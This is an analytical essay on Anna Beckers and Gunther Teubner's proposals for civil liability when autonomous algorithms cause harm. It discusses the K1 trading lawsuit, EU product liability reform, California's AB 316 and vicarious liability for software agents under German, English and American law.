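# Anna Beckers on liability for autonomous algorithms and limited legal personhood

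## The book and the risk it identifies

*Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022) is a book on private law by Anna Beckers, professor of private law and social theory at Maastricht University, and Gunther Teubner, emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt. It is about who is liable to compensate the victim when an algorithm makes its own decision and that decision causes harm. Courts normally make a person pay for someone else's loss only if that person breached a duty. If an algorithm makes a harmful decision even though the people who built, sold and used it all met their legal duties, the victim may have nobody to sue. Beckers and Teubner call this a responsibility gap.

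Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, illustrate the gap with a lawsuit. Li, a Hong Kong tycoon, sued the investment broker Costa for $23 million over trades made by K1, a supercomputer designed to gauge investors' mood from online sources and use it to predict US stock futures. The first simulations looked promising, but in live trading K1 regularly lost large sums. On 14 February 2018, a stop-loss order (an order to sell once a price falls to a set level) cost Li more than $20 million. On Beckers and Teubner's reading, current law leaves Li with the whole loss if Costa met all its duties as a broker.

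Teubner first made the argument alone in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), which identified three new liability risks that software agents bring and proposed a legal status for each that fits the algorithm's role and stops short of full personhood. The book develops this into three liability regimes and compares German, English and American law. Hart published it in January 2022, though Beckers and Teubner's later citations give 2021. *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (Beckers and Teubner 2024) is a heavily revised German edition. It adds generative AI as a new source of responsibility gaps, with the example of a lawyer who filed a brief relying on a judgment that the AI had made up, and ends with five sample cases, one of which is ChatGPT.

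### Between technology and law

Beckers and Teubner object that many reform proposals go straight from a technical property to a legal rule, for example by making operators strictly liable because their systems learn or are opaque. They argue that whether an algorithm is a tool, an agent or something else depends on what people have come to expect of it in a particular kind of use, and that source code alone does not settle this. They call a settled bundle of such expectations a "socio-digital institution". Ochs (2025), a sociologist reviewing the German edition in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, quotes their definition of these institutions as complexes of social expectations, above all about risk, that are at least temporarily stable and form when people use digital technology in social situations. An expectation becomes institutional once people can assume that others share it. Lawyers can then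 work with it fairly directly, since social norms and legal norms have the same if-then form.

The idea places generative AI under two different liability regimes, depending on how it is used. In the German edition, Beckers and Teubner count a text generator among the software agents to which a business may delegate the performance of a contract. They see a different problem when a person and the same sort of program go back and forth over many drafts, because nobody can say afterwards which of the two made the harmful decision.

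The typology comes from computer science. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues distinguished individual, hybrid and collective machine behaviour in a 2019 *Nature* paper, and Beckers and Teubner attach a social institution, a risk and a liability regime to each.

| How the algorithm operates | The authors' example | Risk | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent ("actant") with a task from a user | K1's trading for Li | Autonomy risk: a wrong decision that nobody could foresee or control | The user, under vicarious liability |
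| Human-machine hybrid | Journalists and software sift leaked files together and accuse an innocent company | Association risk: a joint decision that nobody can trace to one human or one algorithm | The members of the network, normally the producer first, under enterprise or network liability |
| Interconnected crowd | The "flash crash" of May 2010, in which trading algorithms reinforced one another | Interconnectivity risk: harm from an opaque web of algorithms | A compensation fund that the industry finances |

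Enterprise liability applies only where the conditions of vicarious liability are not met, and the fund only where neither of the other two regimes is available. The authors think a single rule would make the operator bear risks that producers or a whole industry create. They oppose separate rules for lawnmowers, kitchen appliances and surgical robots just as strongly, because they expect legislators would then act only on politically prominent issues and might impose strict rules on cars while leaving hospital patients unprotected.

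Beckers and Teubner write that algorithms acting in isolation can serve as units of responsibility in only very few situations, and that hybrids and networks are more common. Yet the German edition spends about a hundred pages on single agents and, by Ochs's count, around forty each on hybrids and crowds. If Beckers and Teubner are right about frequency, the regime they develop most fully covers the smallest share of cases.

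Reviewers have mostly welcomed the method. García-Micó, reviewing the English edition, saw the book's main contribution in its use of sociology and computer science, which earlier legal work on algorithms had largely neglected. Ochs also finds the book convincing but considers its use of social theory somewhat selective. The book follows systems theory for crowds, treating technology and society as separate worlds, but for hybrids it relies on the sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, which starts by denying that separation. Ochs does not think lawyers need to worry about this inconsistency. It matters least for single agents, where the book uses both theories to reach the same conclusion.

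### An actor without a mind

Beckers and Teubner's account of digital assistance depends on the conclusion that an algorithm can act. In digital assistance, a person or organisation (the principal) delegates a task to an algorithm that decides for itself how to do it. They argue that this delegation produces two chains of action, the principal's and the algorithm's, which depend on each other but run separately. Such a relation makes sense only if both sides can act. They call the algorithm in this position an actant, Latour's word for something non-human that social practice treats as able to act.

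In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, a short essay based on the 2018 article, Teubner (2019) argues that a program can act even though it has no mind, and compares it to an organisation. A company has no mind either, yet it signs and breaks contracts, and it remains the same debtor when its staff change. Following the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann, Teubner holds that the social reality behind a legal person is a chain of communications, not the people inside it. The chain becomes an actor once its communications refer to the chain itself, so that a self-description emerges ("the bank"), and people attribute events to that self-description as its actions ("the bank refused the loan").

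On this view, software agents are flows of information to which people attribute an identity and actions in much the same way. Teubner argues that they also communicate, using Luhmann's definition of communication as a unity of information, utterance and understanding. All three elements are present when a user queries a software agent, treats the answer as a message from it, finds content in the message and understands it. The exchange is lopsided, and nothing inside the machine need resemble understanding, but Teubner holds that it creates a genuine social system. An algorithm becomes an actor by taking part in such exchanges, above all in economic transactions.

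Auer (2019) makes two objections to this argument in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, a reply published on the same day as Teubner's essay. The first is that digital entities are not shown to be actors just because certain theories model them that way. The second is that even a genuine communicating system need not have rights, since otherwise ecosystems and communities of plants and animals would have them too. The first objection seems to miss Teubner's point slightly, because Teubner's claim was about what people attribute to software, not what software is. But that claim is empirical, and the essay supports it with theory, not with any study of how users regard the programs they deal with. The step from social actor to legal status plainly needs a further argument, which Beckers and Teubner base on the responsibility gap.

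Treating the algorithm as an actor also changes how we describe what can go wrong. An ordinary machine poses a causal danger, in that a part can fail and hurt somebody. Beckers and Teubner argue that an actant is dangerous because, like any other party, it may act differently from what one was entitled to expect. K1's hardware may have worked perfectly, but the problem was its decision. In their sense, the autonomy risk is that an algorithm with a task makes a wrong decision that nobody could foresee or control.

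Besides this general risk, the German edition describes several that are peculiar to digital assistance, which Ochs lists. Individual decisions are hard to pick out from the stream of operations. User and assistant can hardly spell out what they have agreed on. The assistant has wide discretion and may deviate from what the user wanted. Algorithmic processing also carries on stubbornly, regardless of context. The law of agency has long dealt with wide discretion and deviation in human helpers. The difficulty of isolating a single decision is newer and probably worse for a claimant, who must identify a particular wrong to sue. Stubbornness fits older trading software better than present language models, which do respond to context, if not reliably.

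### When an algorithm is autonomous

Not every program is an actant, so there has to be a line. Teubner draws it at decisions under uncertainty and sets three conditions. A software agent acts autonomously in the legal sense when:

1. its programming requires it to decide between alternatives;
2. it has to make that decision by optimising several criteria;
3. a programmer can neither explain its behaviour afterwards nor predict it, and can only correct it after the event.

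Teubner's three conditions do not require intelligence, consciousness, empathy or the capacity to suffer. Nor do they require the ability to learn or to rewrite one's own program, because victims would then get compensation only once software had begun to correct itself without programmers. Teubner still referred to agents that "pursue their own goals" in an English summary of the 2018 article, *Digital Personhood?*. The three conditions do not include this requirement, which suits the theory better because a digital assistant works towards its principal's goals.

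To use an example that is not Teubner's, a program that sells a share whenever the price drops ten per cent below what the owner paid fails the test. In a thin sense it chooses between selling and holding. But it doesn't weigh anything, because one number determines the result, and anyone who can read the code can predict every sale. If the rule was foolish, the person to ask is whoever wrote or set it.

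An AI agent built on a language model and instructed to buy components for a factory passes the test, or comes very close. It searches for suppliers, compares offers, trades price against delivery time and reliability, and places an order. It certainly has alternatives. Whether it "optimises" is less clear, because nobody wrote down weights for the criteria and the trade-off emerges from training, but it does balance several considerations, which is presumably what Teubner meant. Its developers may know roughly how often it picks a bad supplier, but they cannot predict on which order it will do so, and the reasons the agent writes down do not reliably show what produced the choice. They can change the instructions or retrain the model once something has gone wrong.

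K1 is harder to classify than Beckers and Teubner acknowledge. They treat the stop-loss order as the algorithm's own wrongful decision. But if a human had fixed the level in advance, K1 was no different at that moment from the share-selling program. The order comes close to meeting the test only if K1 used its analysis of the market to determine where to set the level, or whether to place the order at all.

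The wording about explanation causes another problem. If nobody could have foreseen that the purchasing agent would choose the bad supplier, engineers might still reconstruct exactly why it did so from its logs. On a strict reading of the test, the agent was then not autonomous, because a programmer can explain the choice. But no human was careless either, so the victim falls into the responsibility gap that the test was supposed to help close. Better tools for explaining AI behaviour would make this more common. The test is probably best read as depending mainly on unpredictability. Beckers and Teubner seem to favour this reading in the German edition, where they base liability on decisions that were unforeseeable beforehand and are found unlawful on later review.

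Auer rejects this reliance on unpredictability. Decisions with unforeseeable results are a technical risk, like those in construction planning or road traffic, and Auer sees no reason why this risk in particular should mark the start of autonomy. Auer also finds the idea of a threshold misleading, because it suggests that growing cognitive and emotional abilities must at some point turn into legal responsibility. Autonomy has a settled meaning in private law, namely the capacity to shape one's own affairs by legal means and on one's own responsibility, for instance by making a binding contract. In this sense it is a principle of law and "no risk" at all, and Auer thinks nothing tangible is left of it once it is reduced to the ability to behave unpredictably.

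Part of this criticism does not apply to Teubner. Auer paraphrases Teubner as saying that nobody can correct the agents' decisions afterwards, but Teubner wrote that programmers can only correct them afterwards. More importantly, Teubner's criterion of autonomy depends on what a discipline studies software agents to find out, not on a tipping point in a scale of mental powers. Lawyers want to know who should answer for harm, so the legal line belongs where humans lose control over a delegated decision, wherever a psychologist or philosopher might say a mind begins. Teubner also does not need Auer's richer concept of autonomy, because an agent that buys components for a factory has no affairs of its own to arrange.

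The comparison with construction and traffic is the stronger part of the objection, and the three conditions do not answer it by themselves, because many things are unpredictable without being anybody's decision. The answer has to come from the distinction between a failing object and a wrong choice. When a beam gives way under a load that no engineer could have foreseen, it makes no sense to ask whether the beam took proper care. But one can ask whether a competent adviser would have placed K1's order, or whether a competent buyer would have picked that supplier. If that is the difference, the agent is an actor because it chooses between options, provided a court can measure that choice against a standard of conduct. Its unpredictability only explains why no human has already done wrong.

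## Why negligence, product and strict liability are said to fall short

Someone who suffers a loss through an algorithm's wrong decision can already sue in negligence, under product liability or, in some fields, under strict liability. Beckers and Teubner argue that none of these covers the autonomy risk. The European Union and California have changed their law since the English book appeared, so parts of the argument need rechecking.

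### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that somebody owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. If an algorithm made the decision, that somebody could be its user, programmer or producer. In the German edition, Beckers and Teubner quote the private law specialist Gerhard Wagner, who says that nobody is liable for a malfunction if the claimant cannot show that a company chose, maintained or monitored its system carelessly. They cite, among other authorities, a German judgment about a traffic light that failed. German courts also treat software as a tool, so they can judge only human conduct.

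Teubner points out that even a customer with a contract bears the loss if the operator can prove that it kept all its own contractual duties. He expects this to happen more often as businesses delegate more contractual work to software and can foresee less of what the software will do.

This is correct, because negligence does not apply where no one was at fault, but it is harder to say how many such cases there are, since courts decide what counts as due care. A court could find it careless to let a purchasing agent place orders without a spending limit, and might well ask why Costa left K1 running after its earlier losses.

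Auer expects that, as systems become more complex, the duty to program and use them carefully will develop into objective rules about who is responsible for which risks and who must prove what. Auer admits that lawyers have yet to work these rules out. They would narrow the liability gap, but courts can extend them only so far under a fault standard, because a court that finds a breach every time an agent makes a mistake no longer really requires fault.

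The European Commission tried to make fault easier to prove with its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022. The directive would have kept each country's fault rules while adding rebuttable presumptions of fault and causation and duties to disclose evidence. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and made it official on 6 October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

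The withdrawal does not much affect Beckers and Teubner's argument. The presumptions would have helped a victim who suspected a breach but could not get the evidence. But a defendant who had taken care could still have rebutted them, leaving the victim in the responsibility gap.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) instead bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". It removes a defence without creating a new claim, so it does not by itself close the responsibility gap. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that the existing negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. A plaintiff who relies on that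 rule must still prove the lack of care.

A company that was careful can defend itself by proving so, without blaming its AI. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* also expressly allows it to present evidence about causation and foreseeability, which matters a good deal for the autonomy risk. The section stops defendants from excusing themselves by treating the algorithm as a separate wrongdoer. Beckers and Teubner also want to treat the algorithm as a separate wrongdoer, but to make the user liable for its acts.

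### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. Beckers and Teubner accept that these claims remain available for faults in programming, manufacturing and monitoring. They object that the rules treat an algorithm as a defective object and ignore its ability to decide. A system can work as designed, with no fault that an engineer would want to repair, and still make a decision that no competent person would have made.

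They made this argument in 2023, before the EU replaced its 1985 product liability law. The new law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while the old law continues to govern earlier ones. The new directive defines software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's own device or in the cloud, and their developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

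"Information", however, is not a product. The preamble gives e-books and media files as examples, but it is unclear how courts will apply the exclusion to a chatbot. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the claimant will call the system defective, and the developer may reply that the claim is about the content of an answer, which is information.

Under the directive, courts must consider how a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale affects its safety. Manufacturers normally escape liability for defects that arise after a product reaches the market, but they lose this defence if the defect comes from software or missing safety updates within their control. The preamble extends this to machine-learning algorithms and adds that makers should have to pay for harm from "unexpected behaviour" if they designed the product so that such behaviour could emerge.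 If continuous learning changes a system substantially, the law treats the changed system as a newly marketed product. A maker can therefore no longer escape liability just by arguing that the system taught itself the harmful behaviour.

The victim also gets help with proof. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A claimant suing over an AI system can establish this difficulty without explaining how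 the system works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

None of this changes the definition of a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the preamble expressly separates safety from fitness for use. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen, though over thousands of scans it misses fewer than radiologists do. The maker can plausibly argue that patients got more safety than they were entitled to expect. But a court that judged the single decision, as it would a radiologist's, could find it plainly wrong. Because every copy of the software is the same, a court that treats one bad decision as proof of a defect in effect finds every copy defective.

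The preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour favours the patient, but the article it explains only requires courts to take learning into account. Beckers and Teubner's distinction between a defect and a wrong decision therefore still holds, though it is now less secure in cases of injury. A manufacturer may also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence probably won't cover familiar failings such as a language model's tendency to make things up, because developers know about them even if they cannot predict the next instance. Member states may restrict or exclude the defence under certain conditions.

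The types of loss that the directive covers are a much clearer limit. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use professionally, with some exceptions even for these. Some invented cases illustrate these limits, assuming in each that the claimant has proved a defect.

| What the AI system does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
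|---|---|
| A delivery robot injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A computer assistant erases a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, for the resulting material loss |
| The same assistant erases a company's customer records | No, because the data are professional |
| A trading program loses a client's savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A recruitment tool rejects applicants because of their sex | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
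| A household robot wrecks itself | No, because the directive excludes damage to the product itself |

Li's claim would fail under the new directive even with conclusive proof that K1 was defective. So would a claim by the factory whose purchasing agent picked a bad supplier, since the factory's owner is a company and its loss is financial. Such financial losses are the typical harms of software that trades, buys and advises, which Beckers and Teubner mostly have in mind when they write about digital assistance. The directive closes much of the gap for bodily injury and damage to consumers' property, but almost none of it for financial loss.

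Bertolini (2025), a private lawyer who also directs a research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI, criticises the reform more harshly in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament. Bertolini describes it as a set of procedural changes that leave the old weaknesses in place. Claimants brought few cases under the 1985 law and won even fewer. Liability under the new directive still depends on a product's safety, not its performance, and still excludes damage to the product itself, which may be the largest loss when an expensive autonomous machine fails. The directive has not yet applied to any product, so it is too early to know whether its new presumptions will make claims more successful.

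National law largely governs what the directive does not cover. The directive expressly preserves contract claims and claims that do not depend on a defect, so a country could make users liable for their algorithms' wrongs without breaching it. Rimkute (2025) argues in *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal* that EU law may still influence how national courts handle such cases.

### Strict liability

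Victims have the least to prove under strict liability. They must show only that the dangerous thing or activity caused a kind of harm that the rule covers. Most of the German authors Teubner discusses want legislators to extend strict liability to autonomous software. Teubner considers this a fundamental mistake. Legislators impose strict liability on things that are dangerous but useful enough to permit, so the operator acts lawfully but must still pay for the harm. Courts therefore do not ask whether anything unlawful happened. Teubner argues that they need to ask this about a software agent, because the danger lies in its decisions.

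Competition shows most clearly why this matters. If a sales agent wins a rival's customers by offering a better price, the rival loses money, but nobody thinks it should get damages. The rival does have a good claim if the agent wins them by spreading lies about its products, even though the loss may be no bigger. The agent causes the loss in both cases, so causation alone cannot be used to distinguish them. Teubner makes the same point about the right of personality, where a court must weigh both sides' interests before it can call an intrusion unlawful.

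Teubner also complains that strict liability rules usually exclude purely financial loss or protect only a few interests, such as life and property. Beckers and Teubner, discussing K1, warn that strict liability would "open the floodgates", because the broker would have to pay for every loss the algorithm caused, whether or not it acted unlawfully. The two complaints are compatible, although one treats strict liability as too narrow and the other as too broad. A rule that ignores unlawfulness is tolerable while it covers only physical injury and property damage, since there is usually a case for compensating those anyway. If it also covered financial loss, investors could claim for every unlucky trade. Legislators can keep the rule narrow and leave Li without compensation, or widen it and make brokers liable for ordinary market losses.

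The argument is much weaker for physical injury. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot would prefer not to have to prove that the robot made a wrong decision, and it is hard to see what the law gains by requiring that proof. Strict liability also suits unpredictable behaviour better than Teubner suggests. German law makes the owner of a pet dog liable for its bites without proof of fault, even though a dog is dangerous because of how it may behave.

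Bertolini wants strict liability for high-risk AI systems to fall on a single operator, whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. Victims would know whom to sue without having to work out which of several companies caused the harm. The operator could insure against the risk, pass the cost on in its prices, and recover money from others in the supply chain. This partly answers Beckers and Teubner's worry that strict liability makes operators pay for risks that producers create, although the operator would still have to win its recovery claims.

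The study compares four options for the EU. Bertolini ranks strict liability first and a specific fault-based rule for high-risk systems second, and rejects both withdrawing the AI Liability Directive and keeping it unchanged. Bertolini considers keeping it unchanged even worse than withdrawal because it would add complexity and obstruct better legislation later. The Commission approved the withdrawal the month Bertolini finished the study. Bertolini expected the withdrawal to produce a patchwork of national rules, and pointed to Germany's law on automated driving and an Italian bill on AI.

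Bertolini's proposal would most help people physically injured by high-risk systems, and would be less useful to someone like Li. If "high-risk" means what it does in the EU's AI Act, it includes credit scoring but not investment trading, so the rule would not cover a system like K1.

### Whether the gap needs closing

All of these criticisms assume that an uncompensated loss is a problem, which Auer denies. Damages are the exception in private law, and a loss normally stays with the person who suffers it unless somebody else is responsible. Auer thinks that the great majority of harmful events are accidents in the legal sense, for which nobody pays, and that this is no scandal. The law has a good reason to accept these losses, because people need to be able to meet their duties without fearing liability so much that they can hardly act. Harm that involves a software agent is no different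 in principle, so the fact that a victim gets nothing does not by itself show that somebody should pay.

Auer is right as a matter of logic. The term "responsibility gap" already suggests a defect in the law, and Beckers and Teubner need to explain why this particular gap is one. According to Ochs, they argue in the German edition that lawyers who insist that only humans can act end up giving immunity to those who cause the harm, which leads to an oversupply of the harmful activity. They also quote the philosopher Christian List, who warns that people and firms could delegate high-risk decisions to AI systems to avoid responsibility for them.

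The argument about oversupply is economic. Two brokers, one with human traders and one with an algorithm, might make mistakes that cost clients the same amount each year. If only the first has to compensate its clients, the algorithm looks cheaper even if it trades no better. Brokers will switch to it because their clients bear part of the cost. A business that keeps the profits of delegation and leaves the losses to others has a reason to delegate more. Many of the accidents Auer has in mind are different, since events such as lightning strikes don't become more frequent when victims go uncompensated.

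This reply has limits. Clients who understand the risk can demand lower fees or refuse to deal with an algorithm, so the distortion should be worst for strangers, who have no contract to negotiate. Too much liability can also cause the opposite problem by discouraging useful systems, which is close to Auer's own concern. The size of the effect is an empirical question. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has made manufacturers invest more in safety. That finding concerns how carefully firms act rather than how much they do, but it is a reason not to assume that liability rules change behaviour exactly as the theory predicts.

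Even if the reply succeeds, it supports making the delegating business pay, which strict liability would also do. Strict liability would probably reduce the activity more, because the business would also pay for harmful decisions that were not wrongful. The case for a rule based on wrongful decisions is strongest for financial loss, where a court needs a way to distinguish a bad trade from an unlucky one.

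## How the user becomes liable for the algorithm's wrong

Beckers and Teubner would let the victim sue whoever gave the algorithm its task. In their 2023 article, Beckers and Teubner make that person or organisation liable if:

1. it delegated a task to an algorithm;
2. the task required the algorithm to make autonomous decisions;
3. the algorithm acted wrongfully in a way that no programmer could have foreseen or explained;
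4. the action breached a duty of care in contract or tort;
5. the victim can prove that the action caused the damage.

Suppose a translation agency promises a client an accurate German version of a supply contract and gives the job to an AI agent. The agent turns "within 30 days" into "after 30 days", and the client misses a deadline and loses €50,000. The agency delegated the task to an agent that had to decide for itself, choosing among many possible wordings and weighing accuracy against legal usage and style. Nobody could have predicted an error in that particular sentence. The mistranslation broke the agency's promise of accuracy, and with a correct translation the client would have met the deadline. The agency is therefore liable for the loss, even if it picked a good system and checked a sensible sample of pages.

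The user, as principal, is therefore the only one liable, and compensation follows the ordinary principles of contract and tort law. This means it can include financial loss, which most strict liability rules leave out, such as the client's €50,000.

### Contract

Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, a party that uses other people to perform its contract is liable for their fault as if it were its own. If a human translator employed by the agency had confused the time limits, the agency would owe compensation however carefully it had chosen and supervised that employee. In the German edition, Beckers and Teubner report that most German lawyers refuse to apply section 278 to software, because an algorithm lacks the legal capacity to be a helper. On that view, the client can recover only if the agency itself breached the contract. Firms already use care robots, robo-advisers, text generators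 and medical expert systems to perform their contracts.

Teubner argues that the law should change to ensure equal treatment. A principal who would be liable for a human helper's breach should also be liable when it gives the same task to a software agent. This is hard to dispute from the client's side, because the client ordered a translation, has no say in who or what produces it, and benefits from the agency's savings only if the price falls.

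But firms have always replaced people with machines, and German law does not hold them liable whenever a machine fails through nobody's fault. A shop that replaces its cashier with a vending machine has also given a human's task to a device. Equal treatment therefore helps the client only if the translation agent resembles the employee more than it resembles the vending machine. The principle that a firm that profits from dividing up its work should bear the risks of doing so would cover the vending machine too. Without the claim that algorithms make decisions, Beckers and Teubner's argument would extend to every machine.

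Beckers and Teubner's third condition, unforeseeability, is also hard to reconcile with equal treatment, because an agency is liable for its human translator's mistakes whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. They include the condition to separate the algorithm's wrongs from those of programmers, producers and operators, whom the victim can sue under existing law. But a developer may know that its system reverses a time limit in one contract out of ten thousand and still be reasonable in selling it, because human translators make that mistake more often. If knowing the error rate counts as foresight, the client can neither use the new rule nor prove negligence.

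The condition therefore has to refer to the particular mistake. Even then, it lets the agency argue that some programmer could have explained what happened. The 2023 article leaves open whether the client must prove that no programmer could have, about a system the client has never seen. Dropping the condition would be simpler and closer to section 278.

### Tort

A victim who has no contract must rely on tort law. Beckers and Teubner give Google's autocomplete as one example, since the phrases it suggests can violate people's fundamental rights. Ochs explains that in such cases they treat the algorithm as a *Verrichtungsgehilfe*, the German term for someone who carries out tasks under another's direction.

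Here, treating software like a human helper gives Beckers and Teubner less than they want. Section 831 of the German Civil Code makes a principal liable for the harm that such a helper unlawfully causes, but the principal avoids liability by proving that it chose and supervised the helper with due care. If users of software had the same defence, the responsibility gap would reopen, because it consists of cases in which the user was careful. The five conditions contain no such defence, so Beckers and Teubner's rule is stricter than the German rule for human helpers, and they need a separate argument for the difference. English and American law suits them better, because an employer there is liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired them.

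The promised compensation for financial loss would also be limited in tort. The main provision of German tort law protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not a person's wealth as such. English courts are similarly reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence. Teubner calls such limits unacceptable for software agents when strict liability imposes them. A rule that follows established tort principles would still have many of the same limits, so it would help the agency's client far more than a stranger who loses money.

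A Canadian tribunal has made a company pay for its software's mistake without treating the software as a helper. *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), an overview of AI disputes by the law firm Collyer Bristow, describes the case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but the airline's policy, to which the chatbot linked, required passengers to apply beforehand. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was an agent, servant or representative. The tribunal found it remarkable to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation.

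Under Beckers and Teubner's rule, the airline's argument would have supported the customer's claim, because a principal is liable for its agent. The customer did not need the rule, though, because courts can easily treat statements on a company's website as the company's own. That is harder with a trade, or with a diagnosis that no human at the hospital made.

### The reasonable algorithm

Courts decide whether a person breached a duty of care by comparing what they did with what a careful person in the same role would have done. Somebody who tried their best can still fall short. It is odd to talk of software breaching a duty of care, because software cannot be careless in the sense of not bothering, but the courts' test does not require that kind of carelessness in people either.

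Teubner relies on this development, and his clearest example is how contracts are made. Germany's Federal Court of Justice no longer requires a person to know that they are making a binding declaration, as long as others could take the person's conduct as binding and the person should have realised this. Teubner thinks programmers can build knowledge of such social norms into software, and he expects even fewer difficulties with liability for helpers.

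For tort, the German edition has a section on the "reasonable algorithm", which is also the title of a 2018 article by Karni Chagal-Feferkorn that Beckers and Teubner cite. A court using this standard would have to decide what to compare the algorithm with. If every diagnostic program on the market misses a kind of tumour that radiologists regularly spot, comparing the algorithm with other programs would leave the patient without compensation. Equal treatment therefore favours competent human performance as the minimum standard. Where software can do more than people, this standard is too low. If an agent can check every date in a contract within a second, for example, the standard should generally require it to do so.

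The human minimum can increase a user's liability even when the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than people did. In an invented example, a hospital's radiologists miss 20 out of 1,000 tumours. Fifteen of those are so hard to see that missing them is not negligent, so the hospital is liable for the other five. It then buys a program that misses only ten, but any competent radiologist would have noticed all ten, so the hospital is liable for all of them.

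A court could avoid this by looking at the program's overall record, as in product liability, but the patient would then lose the benefit of having the court judge the individual decision. Beckers and Teubner want that benefit, so they probably have to accept that a safer system can sometimes cost its user more. That might still be right as compensation for the ten patients, but it is plainly bad as an incentive to adopt better software.

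The standard also doesn't cover wrongs that depend on a state of mind. In English law, for example, deceit requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Asking what a reasonable algorithm would have said does not establish either.

### K1 in theory and in court

Beckers and Teubner apply their rule to K1 as a dispute in which Li sues Costa. The actual lawsuit was between their companies, and Costa's sued first. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), by lawyers who had read the pleadings, Costa's firm, Tyndaris, claimed about $3 million in unpaid fees from Li's investment company, VWM. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

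Bloomberg's *Can You Sue a Robot When it Loses Your Fortunes?* gives the most detailed account of the trade, drawing on the court filings. On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1, which came from the Austrian company 42.cx, ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures, a position that would profit if the index rose. US inflation figures were then worse than expected, and the index fell. A stop-loss set at 1.4 per cent closed the position, and the fund lost $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours.

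| Condition | Beckers and Teubner's analysis | Facts and disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Costa delegated his duties of portfolio management to K1 | Tyndaris agreed to manage VWM's account using K1 |
| Autonomous decision | K1 decided on the stop-loss order | Li said he was told that K1 would set the level daily; Costa said he had told Li that humans would |
| Unforeseeable wrong | The order was an unlawful decision by the algorithm | No court examined this |
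| Breach of duty | K1 breached Costa's contractual duties to Li | Li's lawyers called the threshold "crude and inappropriate" |
| Causation | The order caused the loss | The index recovered within hours, so a wider threshold might have avoided the loss |

The argument over the stop-loss matters most. Simmons & Simmons describe K1 as the system that was supposed to set the stop-loss levels. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, told Bloomberg that K1 was not designed to do this. He said K1 only produced signals about investors' mood, and Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on them. If a person at Tyndaris set the stop-loss at 1.4 per cent, VWM should have challenged that decision directly.

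The morning purchase is more likely to have been K1's own decision. But a wrong forecast isn't a breach, since every trader makes them regularly. VWM would have to show that a competent manager would not have taken a $1.5 billion position just before the inflation figures, which come out on dates known in advance. That argument is at least plausible. It depends on Tyndaris having let K1 trade on its own signals, but not on who set the stop-loss.

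The trial was due in 2020, but the parties settled that May without a judgment on the AI issues, according to Collyer Bristow. VWM's claim fits Beckers and Teubner's argument poorly, because it was about what a human salesman had told a client. The trial would also have considered whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager when it used K1. VWM could have won on either point under existing law. The case illustrates a responsibility gap only if the humans had met all their duties, as Beckers and Teubner assume.

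### User or producer

If the conditions are met, Tyndaris pays and 42.cx does not, unless K1 was defective. Simmons & Simmons likewise warn fund managers that customers may hold them accountable for a system they merely licensed from someone else. NZ Herald's *So who caused the loss of Li's lamented millions?* also considers whether Costa personally, the staff who ran K1 day to day, or the software developer might be liable.

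Critics whom Beckers and Teubner discuss think it unfair for the user to bear the whole risk. They would treat the producer as a principal too, including the "back-end operator" that supplies updates and similar services after the sale. Beckers and Teubner answer that each party should bear the risk it has taken on. The user accepted the risk of delegating a task, while the producer bears the risks of programming, manufacturing and monitoring, for which product liability remains available.

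This answer assumes part of what it needs to prove. A user takes a risk by delegating, but the producer also takes one when it sells a system whose decisions nobody can predict, and it is paid for doing so. In *Robot Liability*, Wagner (2018) mainly argues against legal personality for robots, which he expects to push the cost of accidents onto users. He urges policymakers to concentrate on product liability instead, because manufacturers control how the product operates by designing its algorithms.

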